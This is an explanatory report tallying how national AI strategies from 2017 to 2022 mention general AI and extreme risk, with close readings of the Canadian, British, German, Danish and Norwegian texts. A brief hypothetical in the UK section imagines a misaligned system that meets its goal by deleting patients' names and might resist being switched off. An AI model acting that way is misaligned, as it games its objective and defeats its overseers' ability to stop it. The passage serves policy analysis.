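# General AI and existential risk in national AI strategies, 2017–2022

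## What is a national AI strategy, and what counts as a mention of general AI or extreme risk?

A national AI strategy is a document in which a government sets out its goals for artificial intelligence (AI) across the whole economy and how it will pursue them. Canada announced the first one in March 2017. Dozens of governments followed over the next five years, mostly with plans for research funding, training, data, industry and ethics.

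In those same years, some AI researchers were debating much larger prospects, including machines as versatile as people, machines that people could no longer control, and even human extinction. Reading the strategies shows whether they mention these prospects, but the answer depends on which documents count as strategies and what counts as a mention. Canada's case already raises both problems.

### Canada's four paragraphs

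Canada's strategy first appeared in the Government of Canada's *Budget 2017* (2017), published on 22 March, where it takes up four paragraphs, about 260 words, between a passage on smart cities and one on financial technology. The government proposed $125 million for a "Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy for research and talent". The money was for keeping and attracting leading academics, training more graduate students, and getting the research centres in Montréal, Toronto–Waterloo and Edmonton to work together. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which already ran a well-known programme on machine learning, would administer it.

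Neither the four paragraphs nor the official announcement eight days later, Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), mentions general AI, superintelligence or extreme risk. The only concern in the four paragraphs is that Canadian talent and ideas might go abroad before Canada could profit from them. CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a web page whose surviving copy dates from September 2018, lists "global thought leadership" on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI as one of its four goals. It describes working groups that would study those implications and publish their findings, but it does not mention general AI or extreme risk either. Canada therefore counts as a country with no mention.

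Naming people who might have raised the subject of extreme risk doesn't count as a mention of it, because a name isn't a statement of policy. A box beside the budget text praises Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning who later warned publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. The advisory committee on CIFAR's page included Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk.

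Canada's 260-word strategy doesn't mention general AI or extreme risk, but readers can probably infer very little from that. It was a budget item about research chairs and had no natural place for such topics. Its 50-page successor, the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), includes a $50 million expansion of the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the finding that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity.

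### How fast the strategies spread, and why nobody agrees on the number

*Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), a survey for CIFAR, counted 18 national AI strategies by November 2018. Nine had specific policies and funding, and the other nine were "guiding documents" that set objectives for later. Ten more governments had said they would publish a strategy within about a year. The survey is inconsistent about whether the 18 include Canada. Dutton writes in one place that 18 countries followed Canada and in another that 17 did. The second figure fits the rest of the survey better, since he puts Canada's own strategy in one of his groups.

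Two years later the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), part of an annual survey of the field from Stanford University, reported that more than 30 countries and regions besides Canada had national AI strategies by December 2020. Its list has 32 entries, including Canada and the European Union. Another 22 strategies were in development. A later edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2023* (2023), lists 62 national AI strategies by December 2022.

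These numbers reflect a real surge in strategies, but they don't form one consistent series because people were counting different things. Dutton defined a strategy as a set of coordinated government policies meant to maximize the benefits of AI and minimize its downsides. The United States had no strategy by that definition in 2018, although it was spending heavily on AI research. The AI Index defined a strategy as a policy document and listed the American AI Initiative of 2019. Both left out broad digital plans in which AI is one topic among many, such as Brazil's E-Digital Strategy.

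Announcing a strategy, funding a programme and publishing a text are also separate steps that are easy to confuse. Singapore launched a national AI programme in 2017 with a pledge of 150 million Singapore dollars but published its strategy only in 2019, so Dutton listed it as having a funded strategy a year before the document came out. According to the AI Index, Argentina's plan was still unpublished in December 2020, yet Stanford HAI later listed it under 2019.

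*National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, a running list kept by the company AiLab, uses a stricter definition than the other lists. It counts only stand-alone strategies that a government has released, so it classifies India's text as a discussion paper and Mexico's as a white paper. The list is a bit rough, since it gives a total of 21 released strategies but names 22, and it includes Singapore under both "released" and "planned". The table compares the four lists for some of the countries on which they disagree.

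| Country | Dutton, November 2018 | AI Index, December 2020 | Stanford HAI, December 2022 | AiLab, undated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | funded strategy | announced only | 2018 | "other" initiative |
| Denmark | funded strategy | not on the list | 2019 | March 2019 |
| Japan | guiding document | 2017 | 2019 | March 2017 |
| South Korea | funded strategy | 2019 | 2020 | July 2017 |
| United Kingdom | funded strategy | 2018 | 2021 | planned |

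This matters a good deal for a search of the texts, though most of it is harmless if the aim is to show that governments were getting interested in AI. The British entries for 2018 and 2021 refer to two different documents, and a reader who opens the wrong one will report the wrong result for the country. The same is true for Japan and South Korea.

### The terms

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Narrow AI is built for particular tasks, such as translating text or reading X-rays. Older strategies often call the two "strong AI" and "weak AI". The philosopher John Searle introduced those terms in 1980 to discuss whether a computer program could literally have a mind, but policy writers usually use them to describe breadth of ability. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every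 field. Some texts also mention "the singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer follow or predict what happens.

The newer term "general-purpose AI" does not by itself count as a mention of general AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and today's chatbots fit that definition. A system can be general-purpose in this sense and still fall well short of what people can do.

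An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of enormous harm from which humanity could recover. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. "Extreme risk" covers all of these where advanced AI is the cause.

Loss of control is the hardest of these terms to define, and official definitions of it are recent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models uses a broader definition that doesn't require the loss to be lasting.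 As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it covers the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model.

All of these definitions were written after the strategies, so a strict test would exclude passages that plainly express the same fear in looser words. The European wording is closest to the sense used for the tally. The *International AI Safety Report* also distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which people lose control without any such behaviour. The tally includes warnings of both kinds, whether that a machine may resist its operators or that people may hand over so many decisions that they can't take them back.

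General AI and extreme risk need separate columns because a strategy can mention one without the other. A government may want general AI and see no danger in it, or it may fear a catastrophe from much simpler systems. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) observes that many proposed scenarios of misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, assume AGI or even superintelligence. It argues that existing and near-term AI could already affect existential risks that arise from other sources. A strategy that warned of AI setting off a nuclear war would therefore count under extreme risk, even if it never mentioned general AI.

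### The trouble with "long-term"

"Long-term", which people often use to describe this whole side of AI policy, is close to useless as a search term or category because governments also use it for unrelated plans. In the first sentence of its March 2017 announcement, the Department of Finance Canada describes the budget as the next step in a "long-term plan to create jobs and strengthen the middle class", but in the United Kingdom's 2021 strategy, "long term risk" refers to general AI.

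Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, traced the confusion through the research literature. They found that writers who divide AI issues into near-term and long-term are mixing up four different scales:

- Capabilities: does the issue concern the AI systems of today, or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: do the effects arrive now, or far into the future?
- Certainty: is the issue well understood, or speculative?
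- Extremity: does the writer care about effects of every size, or chiefly about very large ones?

A single definition can mix two scales. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, who defined near-term issues by their timing (those society is "grappling with today") and long-term issues by the technology (those that arise when AI is "much more advanced"). An issue that arises today and lasts for a century doesn't clearly fit either category. For instance, they ask whether injustices from present-day algorithms could have irreversible effects on inequality, in which case a less advanced system would have a very long-lasting impact.

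The mix-up also leads people to argue about different questions. To dispute the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey of experts, most of whom did not expect such AI soon. As others pointed out, Bostrom's argument, which was about extremity rather than timing, did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon.

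Of the four scales, only capability and extremity determine which strategies count. A passage is a mention of general AI if the capabilities it describes are general enough, and a mention of extreme risk if the harm is extreme enough. A forecast of unemployment in 2040 is long-term on the scale of impacts, but it is excluded because it describes neither general AI nor an extreme risk. Certainty does not affect whether a passage counts, but it helps to classify the mention, since a government that calls superintelligence speculative usually goes on to set the subject aside.

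### Five kinds of mention

The tally sorts mentions into five kinds, to distinguish a government that wants to build general AI from one that fears it or one that only defines the term. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | What the passage does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition only | Explains the term and moves on | "Experts distinguish narrow AI, which performs one task, from general AI, which would match human abilities." |
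| Exclusion or dismissal | Sets the subject aside as out of scope, remote or fanciful | "General AI remains science fiction, and this strategy deals only with the AI we have." |
| Ambition | Treats general AI as something to build | "By 2035 our laboratories will be among the first to create general AI." |
| Risk noted | Describes an extreme risk and promises nothing | "Some scientists warn that highly advanced systems could escape human control." |
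| Risk with a commitment to act | Describes an extreme risk and names a measure against it | "Because such systems could escape human control, the ministry will fund research on how to keep them safe and will report on it every year." |

Some passages will not fit neatly into one of these categories. A definition that ends "but such systems do not yet exist" could be a definition or a mild dismissal. It counts as an exclusion if the government uses the remark to narrow what its strategy covers, and as a definition if the remark only completes the explanation.

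The distinction between noting a risk and committing to act on it is more important, because it separates statements of concern from policy. A commitment must specify an action, such as funding a programme, setting up a body, commissioning a study or monitoring a development, so "We must remain vigilant" does not qualify. The action must also address the extreme risk. If a strategy mentions the dangers of superintelligence in its introduction and later funds work on biased hiring software, that funding does not count as a commitment on superintelligence.

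Ordinary safety language is the hardest to classify. Strategies often include calls for "human oversight" or "human-centred AI". These terms usually refer to modest measures, such as having an official check a computer's decision on a benefit claim, though a generous reader could take them as concern about loss of control. Such a passage counts only if it mentions that people might become unable to direct, correct or stop the system. For the same reason, passages on job losses, data leaks and rules for self-driving cars don't count, although these issues are serious.

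Canada's 2026 strategy falls outside the period, but it is a good test of what counts as a mention. It reports that half of Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity. This would count as a mention of extreme risk, though a weak one, because the government is relaying public opinion, not endorsing it. The $50 million for the safety institute appears in a separate passage about tracking emerging risks and evaluating models. The strategy does not connect the two, so reading them together as a commitment against extreme risk would be an inference.

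One strategy can contain several kinds of mention, and the tally records each of them.

### Which documents count

The tally covers 35 countries, with one document for each. To be included, a document had to be adopted by the government as its own, deal with AI across the economy, and date from between March 2017 and December 2022. The tally leaves out many smaller countries' strategies, so it can only suggest what strategies outside these 35 would show.

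This report includes Canada's strategy on a somewhat generous reading of the definition. Dutton classed it as a strategy for "research and talent", and on a strict view it is hardly an economy-wide plan. But the government called it a national strategy, the budget text describes benefits in sectors from agriculture to finance, and it would make little sense to leave out the document that began the wave of national strategies.

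If a country published more than one strategy in the period, the tally uses only one. Japan issued AI strategies in 2017 and 2019. The United Kingdom had the Sector Deal of 2018, an agreement between government and industry, and the full strategy of 2021, which is the one used in the tally. The choice of edition can change a country's result, so each entry has to specify the edition used.

Reports that a government commissioned from outsiders do not count as its strategy, however influential they were, because ministers can ignore the bolder parts, which may well include those about general AI. In France, the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani wrote *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, which the government released in March 2018 alongside the official strategy. The strategy drew heavily on Villani's report, and AiLab links to the report as though it were the strategy. In Britain,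 an independent review by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti made 18 recommendations in October 2017. Dutton notes that many of them were included in the Sector Deal six months later. Relevant passages in commissioned reports, research plans and ethics guidelines are noted separately.

The European Union's plan is also outside the count, since the European Union is not a country.

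### What the search looks for

Many national AI strategies run to dozens of pages, and many are not in English. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), a comparison of strategies from around the world, lists Bulgaria's as written in Bulgarian, Iceland's in Icelandic, and Argentina's, Chile's and Colombia's in Spanish. A search using only English terms would return nothing from these five, and a careless researcher would record that none of them mentions general AI or extreme risk.

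The table gives the main terms for the larger languages. For the rest the search uses the nearest equivalents.

| Language | General AI | Superintelligence and singularity | Extreme risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | artificial general intelligence, AGI, general AI, strong AI, human-level AI | superintelligence, singularity | loss of control, existential, extinction, catastrophic, threat to humanity |
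| French | intelligence artificielle générale, IA générale, IA forte | superintelligence, singularité | perte de contrôle, risque existentiel |
| German | allgemeine künstliche Intelligenz, starke KI | Superintelligenz, Singularität | Kontrollverlust, existenzielles Risiko |
| Spanish | inteligencia artificial general, IA general, IA fuerte | superinteligencia, singularidad | pérdida de control, riesgo existencial |
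| Portuguese | inteligência artificial geral, IA geral, IA forte | superinteligência, singularidade | perda de controle, risco existencial |
| Italian | intelligenza artificiale generale, IA forte | superintelligenza, singolarità | perdita di controllo, rischio esistenziale |
| Russian | общий, универсальный or сильный искусственный интеллект | суперинтеллект, сингулярность | потеря контроля, экзистенциальный риск |
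| Chinese | 通用人工智能, 强人工智能 | 超级智能, 奇点 | 失控, 生存风险 |
| Japanese | 汎用人工知能, 汎用AI, 強いAI | 超知能, シンギュラリティ | 制御不能, 存亡リスク |
| Korean | 범용 인공지능, 강한 인공지능 | 초지능, 특이점 | 통제 불능, 실존적 위험 |

Languages such as Russian change the endings of words, so searches in them need word stems rather than whole phrases. If a translator turns a phrase for "strong AI" into "powerful AI", an English search for "strong AI" will miss it, so the only safe check is to search the original.

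Someone still has to read each passage that a keyword search finds, because the terms also appear in unrelated contexts. "Strong AI" turns up in phrases like "a strong AI ecosystem", "general AI" in "general AI skills", and "existential" in remarks about small firms facing an existential need to modernise. Missed mentions are harder to catch. A mention counts regardless of its wording, and a sentence about "machines that outgrow their makers" contains none of the terms in the table. A search with no hits is therefore good evidence that a short text contains no mention, but weaker evidence for a long one, unless someone has also read the chapters on ethics and safety.

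Some texts can't be searched because the government took the page down, published only a summary, or issued a scan that software can't read. The tally lists these countries by name but excludes them from the denominator, because being unable to search a text is not evidence about what its government thought. If four of the 35 texts were unsearchable and five of the others contained a mention, the share would be five out of 31.

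## What did the United Kingdom's 2021 strategy say about general AI?

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy*, published on 22 September 2021, is a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Nearly all of it is about skills, data, computing power, investment and regulation. But the chapter on governing AI ends with a short passage, "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", in which the government says it takes the danger of general AI seriously. Two of the chapter's ten actions follow from that passage. The strategy therefore counts as mentioning both general AI and extreme risk, in the category "risk with a commitment to act".

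It's a thin commitment, though, and the government's progress report ten months later didn't mention it.

### The passage, sentence by sentence

Only the first of the passage's eight sentences names AGI. In it, the UK Government says it takes seriously the danger that "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" could pose in the long term, and the "unforeseeable changes" such a system would bring to Britain and other countries.

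A "non-aligned", or misaligned, system has goals that conflict with what people want. For example, a hospital might tell a system to shorten its waiting list, and the system might do so by deleting patients' names. If the system is narrow, somebody will probably notice and fix it. A general system could pursue the wrong goal in many areas at once, and it might infer that it can't reach the goal if someone switches it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes that argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), which the government cites elsewhere in the strategy.

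The strategy doesn't define "non-aligned" or AGI, and "unforeseeable changes" could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction. It also doesn't indicate how likely the government thought such a system was, or how soon it expected one.

In the next two sentences, the government lists concerns that it has to deal with "here and now": deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes, and attacks on consumers or critical infrastructure. It adds that AI could bring risks into everyday life, business and defence as it spreads. These sentences would not count as a mention of extreme risk by themselves.

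The fourth sentence connects present and future risks. As AI "becomes more general", the government wants to protect the country from "bad actors using AI" and from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". This is arguably the clearest part of the passage because it distinguishes people who misuse AI from AI that is dangerous even when nobody misuses it.

In the strategy, the government promises that the Office for AI, its team responsible for AI policy, will coordinate work across departments "to accurately assess long term AI safety and risks". It also promises a "more precise and timely approach" to monitoring progress in AI, but doesn't describe the approach.

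The seventh sentence is mostly about the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers intervene in takeovers that could harm national security. The government would use it against "a small number of potentially concerning actors". The Act might stop a hostile buyer from acquiring an AI company, but it does nothing about a system with the wrong goals, whoever owns it.

The last sentence is the longest and packs in four plans:

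- A separate resilience strategy will review the government's approach to emerging technologies.
- The Ministry of Defence will set out how it develops and uses AI.
- The "emphasis on AI theory" in a new national research programme "will support safety".
- Ministers and the security services will jointly treat "narrow and more general AI" as a security question of the highest rank.

The claim about theory is somewhat overstated. The strategy's earlier description of the research programme lists low-power AI, reasoning, human–AI interaction, mathematical foundations and "trustworthy" AI, but does not mention alignment or catastrophic risk.

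"More general AI" is a weaker term than AGI. Elsewhere the government refers to "AGI and 'more general AI'" as if they were separate, so "more general AI" presumably covers systems that are broader than those of 2021 but less versatile than people.

### The other passage on AGI

Five sentences in the strategy mention AGI. One is in the passage on risk and safety, and the other four are near the front, in a subsection called "The longer term". Those four explain the government's position better.

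The UK Government begins the subsection by cautioning that, since the 1950s, the promised breakthroughs in AI have always remained "about 20 years away". It concedes that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept", but adds that concern about AI safety is not confined to "the fringes of the field". Its "first focus" is on the effects of systems that exist today, but it takes "the firm stance" that it must watch how the technology develops, take the possibility of AGI seriously and steer AI in "a peaceful, human-aligned direction".

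The remark about a "first focus" ranks AGI behind present systems without setting it aside, so it doesn't count as an exclusion. A few lines later, the government accepts a responsibility to look at "the extreme risks that could be made real with AGI", as well as at present threats from technology with both peaceful and hostile uses. That wording matters for the tally because the more famous sentence about non-aligned AGI doesn't describe how bad the outcome could be.

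The footnotes go further than the text. In the UK Government's web version, they cite Russell's book, a 2021 paper by the intelligence agency GCHQ on the ethics of AI, and a 2016 magazine article titled "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", a reply to Oren Etzioni in the dispute over superhuman AI described earlier. The article's title is the only place the word "existential" appears. The government used "extreme" and "catastrophic" instead, and it didn't use "extinction", "superintelligence" or "loss of control".

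The government writes in the subsection that AI could change the world "long before any system 'wakes up'", an unfortunate phrase because it makes AGI sound like a question of machine consciousness. The worry about non-aligned systems doesn't depend on that, since the hospital's system could delete the names without being conscious.

### How much space AGI gets

The passage on risk and safety is about 315 words long, or roughly 2,000 of the 158,606 characters (1.3%) in the text of the UK Government's PDF. Adding the passage "The longer term" brings the share to about 2.4%. Both percentages are slightly too low because the character count includes web links and page headings. A single box on visa routes for AI workers is longer than either passage.

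The two ministers' forewords and the prose of the executive summary do not mention AGI, though the summary table of actions mentions "catastrophic risks". The government also uses two similar terms without referring to AGI, comparing AI to the steam engine as a "general purpose technology" and praising the chip company Graphcore for supporting "general purpose AI".

### What actions 9 and 10 leave out

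The chapter on governing AI ends with ten numbered actions. Action 9 is to "coordinate cross-government processes to accurately assess long term AI safety and risks". Action 10 is to work with the security services, the defence establishment and top researchers to find out how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". Both count as commitments because the government promises to do work on the extreme risk itself.

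The strategy's commitments on long-term AI risk are limited. It gives two examples of what the government's assessment of those risks would include: evaluating technical expertise in government and evaluating "the value of research infrastructure". Both concern whether the state has the people and equipment to understand AI. That is a sensible place to begin, but neither evaluation would show how dangerous a future system might be. The government also doesn't promise to publish the assessment.

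The action on catastrophic risks is even vaguer. The strategy lists partners for it but no department in charge, and gives no example of a catastrophe. Since the aim is only "to understand", the government could have met it with very little work.

Neither action has a budget, but hardly anything else in the strategy came with new money either. The University of Birmingham's *The National AI Strategy* (2021), a commentary from that autumn, noted that the strategy announced no new investments.

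Both actions have rough deadlines in the summary table, which sorts the government's plans into short, medium and long term but words the actions differently from the numbered list. The closest match to the assessment of long-term risks is a plan to set up "horizon scanning functions" (teams that look for early signs of future developments) to make the government more aware of AI safety. The PDF of the strategy schedules this for the next six months, which would mean by about March 2022, while the web version gives six to twelve months.

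The strategy schedules the work on catastrophic risks for the "next 12 months and beyond", which leaves the deadline almost entirely open. The table also words the aim differently, as finding out what public bodies can do to "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". This replaces "prevent" with the weaker "mitigate" and adds progress in AI to the goal.

The government was more specific about other commitments in the strategy. Action 1 in the same list is a White Paper on regulating AI, due in early 2022, and in another chapter the government promised a report in autumn 2022 on funding for AI companies. It also promised to publish numerical indicators for the strategy later, but it didn't attach any to the two actions on long-term and catastrophic risk.

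### Earlier British documents

General AI was missing from two important documents published months before the strategy. One was the *AI Roadmap* of January 2021, in which the AI Council, an independent committee that advised the government, made 16 recommendations for a national strategy. No part of the roadmap covers general AI or extreme risk.

The roadmap calls for planning over "the next 10-50 years", which again shows why "long-term" is a poor search term. It also suggests a "moonshot", meaning an ambitious, high-risk research programme, on methods for "safe, ethical, explainable and reproducible AI". But the AI Council justifies this by saying such methods would speed up the use of AI across the economy, so it treats safety as a means of increasing adoption.

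The council had contact with people who had thought about AGI. It thanks Stuart Russell for contributing, along with Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind aimed to build general AI. The text includes nothing the two men may have said about the subject.

The UK Government also published its *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 February 2021. It covers public trust, data, ethics, jobs, regulation, weapons and the recruitment of researchers. Its only use of "non-aligned" refers to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states listed in a table of definitions of autonomous weapons, rather than to AI.

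The same table includes France's definition of such weapons, which requires "a total absence of human supervision". This comes close to describing loss of control but doesn't count as a mention of it, because a weapon designed to fire without supervision is different from a system that people have become unable to stop. The UK Government doesn't discuss losing the ability to stop a system.

In February 2021 the government was still considering whether to write a national AI strategy. Seven months later it published one with two passages on AGI. The strategy credits the AI Council with a "central role" in gathering evidence, but the council's roadmap hadn't mentioned AGI, so that role doesn't explain who added the passages or why.

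The search did not cover the full texts of the 2017 industry review by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti or the 2018 Sector Deal, so it can't show whether general AI appeared in British policy before 2021. Both were mainly about building an industry. According to the AI Council's *AI Roadmap*, a set of slides from February 2021, the review proposed a council to promote "growth and coordination in the sector", and the deal was meant to strengthen Britain's global position in AI. It would not be surprising if neither mentioned AGI, but that is a guess.

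### How people received it

In online discussion of the strategy, some people who already worried about AI safety were delighted that AGI safety and catastrophic risks were on the government's agenda at all, and one was impressed by the quality of the advice ministers had evidently received. These few comments from sympathetic readers don't show what the wider public or the AI industry thought.

The University of Birmingham commentary is probably closer to how a British AI department read the strategy. It praises the plans for skills, diversity, research and governance, and calls the strategy "reassuringly familiar", with "no real surprises". It doesn't mention AGI. This is odd to a reader who comes from the roadmap and the reply to the Lords, because the passages on AGI were about the least familiar part of the strategy. The writer may have missed them or thought them too minor to discuss.

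The commentary's main complaint was that the strategy gave an impression of "ambitious intentions, awaiting investment". This complaint was about AI research in general, but it also fits the two actions on long-term and catastrophic risk well.

Published criticism of the AGI sentence is hard to find. A critic could have called it slight, citing the missing budget and the 1.3%, or misplaced, on the grounds that AGI is the wrong thing to single out. A later UK Government paper on frontier AI comes close to the second criticism, since it traces a model's risks to what the model can do and how people use it, whether or not it is an AGI. The 2021 strategy partly anticipates this point by warning that many challenges could arrive well before AGI.

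### What the government had reported by the end of 2022

On 18 July 2022, the UK Government published the plan it had promised for carrying out the strategy, the *National AI Strategy - AI Action Plan*. This was its first update on AI work across departments. The table compares the ten actions on governing AI with what the plan reports.

| Action in the 2021 strategy | Progress reported in July 2022 |
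|---|---|
| 1. White Paper on regulation, due early 2022 | Policy paper published; White Paper now expected towards the end of 2022 |
| 2. Roadmap for AI assurance (checking that systems are trustworthy) | Published |
| 3. Pilot of an AI Standards Hub | Pilot announced |
| 4. Work on international rules and standards | Continued work in the OECD, the Council of Europe, UNESCO and other forums |
| 5. Research on trustworthy AI | £8.5 million programme on AI ethics and regulation (the closest match) |
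| 6. The Ministry of Defence's approach to using AI | Policy statement published |
| 7. Standard for algorithmic transparency | Published, with the first pilots complete |
| 8. New guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector | None |
| 9. Assessment of long-term AI safety and risks | None |
| 10. Work on preventing catastrophic risks | None |

The plan doesn't mention AGI, long-term safety or catastrophic risk. It does include some security work. GCHQ was writing internal rules for "ethical and legally compliant AI", and the Ministry of Defence had opened a centre to speed up the armed forces' adoption of AI, but neither project would help anyone anticipate a catastrophe.

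The UK Government had not finished developing the promised indicators either. The data it described were about the size of the country's AI sector. Its governance priorities for the following year were regulation and technical standards.

Officials may have done work that the plan doesn't mention. Work on catastrophic risks with the security services could easily have been secret. The plan also leaves out the new ethics guidance, which wasn't secret, so an omission may just mean that there was no finished product to announce. These explanations are weaker for the assessment of long-term risks. The Office for AI was a civilian team, the plan covers plenty of its other work, and by the PDF's timetable the horizon scanning should have started four months earlier.

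No other public account of work on either action by December 2022 has been found. The government had said it would update the plan every year, so its next report was not due until 2023. The government also hosted an international summit on AI safety that year.

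## What did the other European strategies say?

Germany, Denmark and Norway also mentioned general AI in their national strategies, but in a very different way from Britain. All three governments did so while explaining what AI is, and in those passages none called general AI a danger or promised to do anything about it.

The tally lists sixteen European countries besides the United Kingdom. The search covered all of Estonia's strategy, the opening chapters of the German, Danish, Norwegian and Spanish strategies, and the beginning, conclusion and appendices of Poland's. It did not cover the strategies of France, Finland, Sweden, the Netherlands, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Czechia, Italy or Ireland, so these ten countries are unclassified and not counted in the denominator.

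Searching only part of a strategy can't rule out a mention of general AI elsewhere in it, so Estonia's is the only one of the sixteen that definitely has none. The Spanish and Polish strategies have none in the chapters searched but could have one elsewhere, so those two countries are also excluded from the denominator. The German, Danish and Norwegian strategies definitely mention general AI, but their later chapters could still mention extreme risk.

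The search also began with the countries that seemed most likely to distinguish "strong" from "weak" AI to set strong AI aside, so mentions of strong AI are probably more common among them than among European strategies in general.

### Out of scope, or far away?

A government that distinguishes strong from weak AI may be limiting its strategy to weak AI, or it may be saying that strong AI is remote or impossible. Neither implies the other. Similarly, a transport ministry might leave flying cars out of its ten-year plan because it doesn't expect any. It might also leave out airports, but because another department runs them, not because it expects them to disappear.

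Three strategies contain such a line: the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), the Danish Ministry of Finance and Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and the Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The report by Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019) also contains one, but it is a set of expert proposals to the government rather than a strategy, so it is included only as a useful comparison.

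| Text | Where the passage is | Limits the scope? | View of general AI's prospects | Kind of mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, November 2018 | definition box after the foreword | yes, to "weak" AI | none given | definition and exclusion |
| Denmark, March 2019 | chapter on vision and goals | yes, to AI's current level | possible, but nobody can say when or whether | exclusion |
| Estonian taskforce, May 2019 | section on definitions | yes, "at first" | does not exist yet | exclusion (outside the count) |
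| Norway, January 2020 | section on definitions | no | "a long way" off | definition only |

Germany's strategy is the clearest example of one that limits its scope. The German Federal Government divides AI researchers into two groups, according to whether they take a strong or weak approach to AI. It defines strong AI as systems that "have the same intellectual capabilities as humans, or even exceed them", and weak AI as solving specific problems. It bases its strategy on the weak approach, which it says includes five fields: automated proofs, expert systems, pattern recognition, robotics, and communication between people and machines.

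The box doesn't indicate whether the government thought strong AI was ten years away, a century away or impossible.

The limit is also fairly loose. The list includes machine learning under pattern recognition, and most people trying to build general AI in 2018 were using machine learning. The box describes what the government wanted to use AI for and doesn't rule out any technique that might lead to more general AI.

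The phrase "or even exceed them" is the closest any of these four texts comes to describing superintelligence. The tally lists it under general AI because the government doesn't specify by how much or in how many fields.

Two other passages in the German strategy don't count because neither is about an extreme risk. Elsewhere in the foreword, the government writes that it must anticipate future developments, "including opportunities and risks", as far as possible, because society has too little experience with AI to have settled its relationship with the technology. The government also planned a German observatory for AI, which the strategy lists with workforce skills and works councils.

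Two inquiries, the Data Ethics Commission and a Study Commission of the German parliament, had begun a few weeks before the strategy came out and were due to advise the government later. The government updated the strategy in 2020, but the search did not cover the update, so Germany's entry refers to the 2018 edition.

### Denmark's third stage

The Danish government looks further ahead before it limits the scope of its strategy. It describes AI in three stages. Today's systems mostly do simple tasks in one limited area, such as recognising images, although they often do them faster and more precisely than people. In "the slightly longer term", AI will probably learn several tasks in different areas. The example given is a housekeeping robot that learns to vacuum and tidy up without being programmed separately for each job. In the long term, AI "that resembles human intelligence" could follow.

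Denmark's Ministry of Finance and Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs say it's impossible to know for certain when, "or whether at all", computers will reason at a human level. They base their AI strategy on the technology's current level of development and aim for benefits "within a foreseeable number of years", but concede that later technology will need new measures that they can't predict.

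This counts as an exclusion rather than a dismissal. The government uses the uncertainty to explain what its strategy covers, and it wouldn't have given general AI its own stage if it thought the idea was nonsense.

The government comes close to an ambition for general AI when it sees "great potentials" in the broader AI of the middle stage and wants Denmark to do more AI development to influence it. But this stage, with its example of a robot that can both vacuum and tidy, is far short of general AI, and the government itself separates it from human-like AI. The tally has no category for enthusiasm about this intermediate kind of AI.

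The Danish passage doesn't use the terms "general AI", "AGI" or "strong AI", so a keyword search for them would have missed it, and Denmark would have been recorded as a possible "no mention".

### Norway's odd combination

The Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation gave the subject five sentences under its own subheading, "'Strong' and 'weak' artificial intelligence". The ministry begins by saying that "we are still a long way" from AI that resembles human intelligence, or AGI. It then explains the terms, points out that narrow systems can still be powerful, and argues that progress in many separate areas doesn't necessarily bring AGI any closer.

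The ministry nevertheless includes AGI in its definition, as the last sentence states: "Our definition embraces both 'strong' and 'weak' artificial intelligence."

Norway thought general AI was remote but formally included it anyway. It's hard to see what this achieves. None of the measures in the strategy's summary is about general AI; they concern data, regulation, language resources, networks, computing power, skills and industry. The ministry probably just meant that its definition of AI was broad enough to cover a general system if one ever appeared.

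Norway's passage is also the hardest of the three to classify. It appears in the tally as "definition only" because the ministry didn't use its remark about how far away AGI is to narrow the strategy. A reader who gave more weight to the passage's first and fourth sentences could reasonably call it a mild dismissal. Under either classification, the passage mentions general AI but not extreme risk.

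### Mentions that didn't reach the strategy

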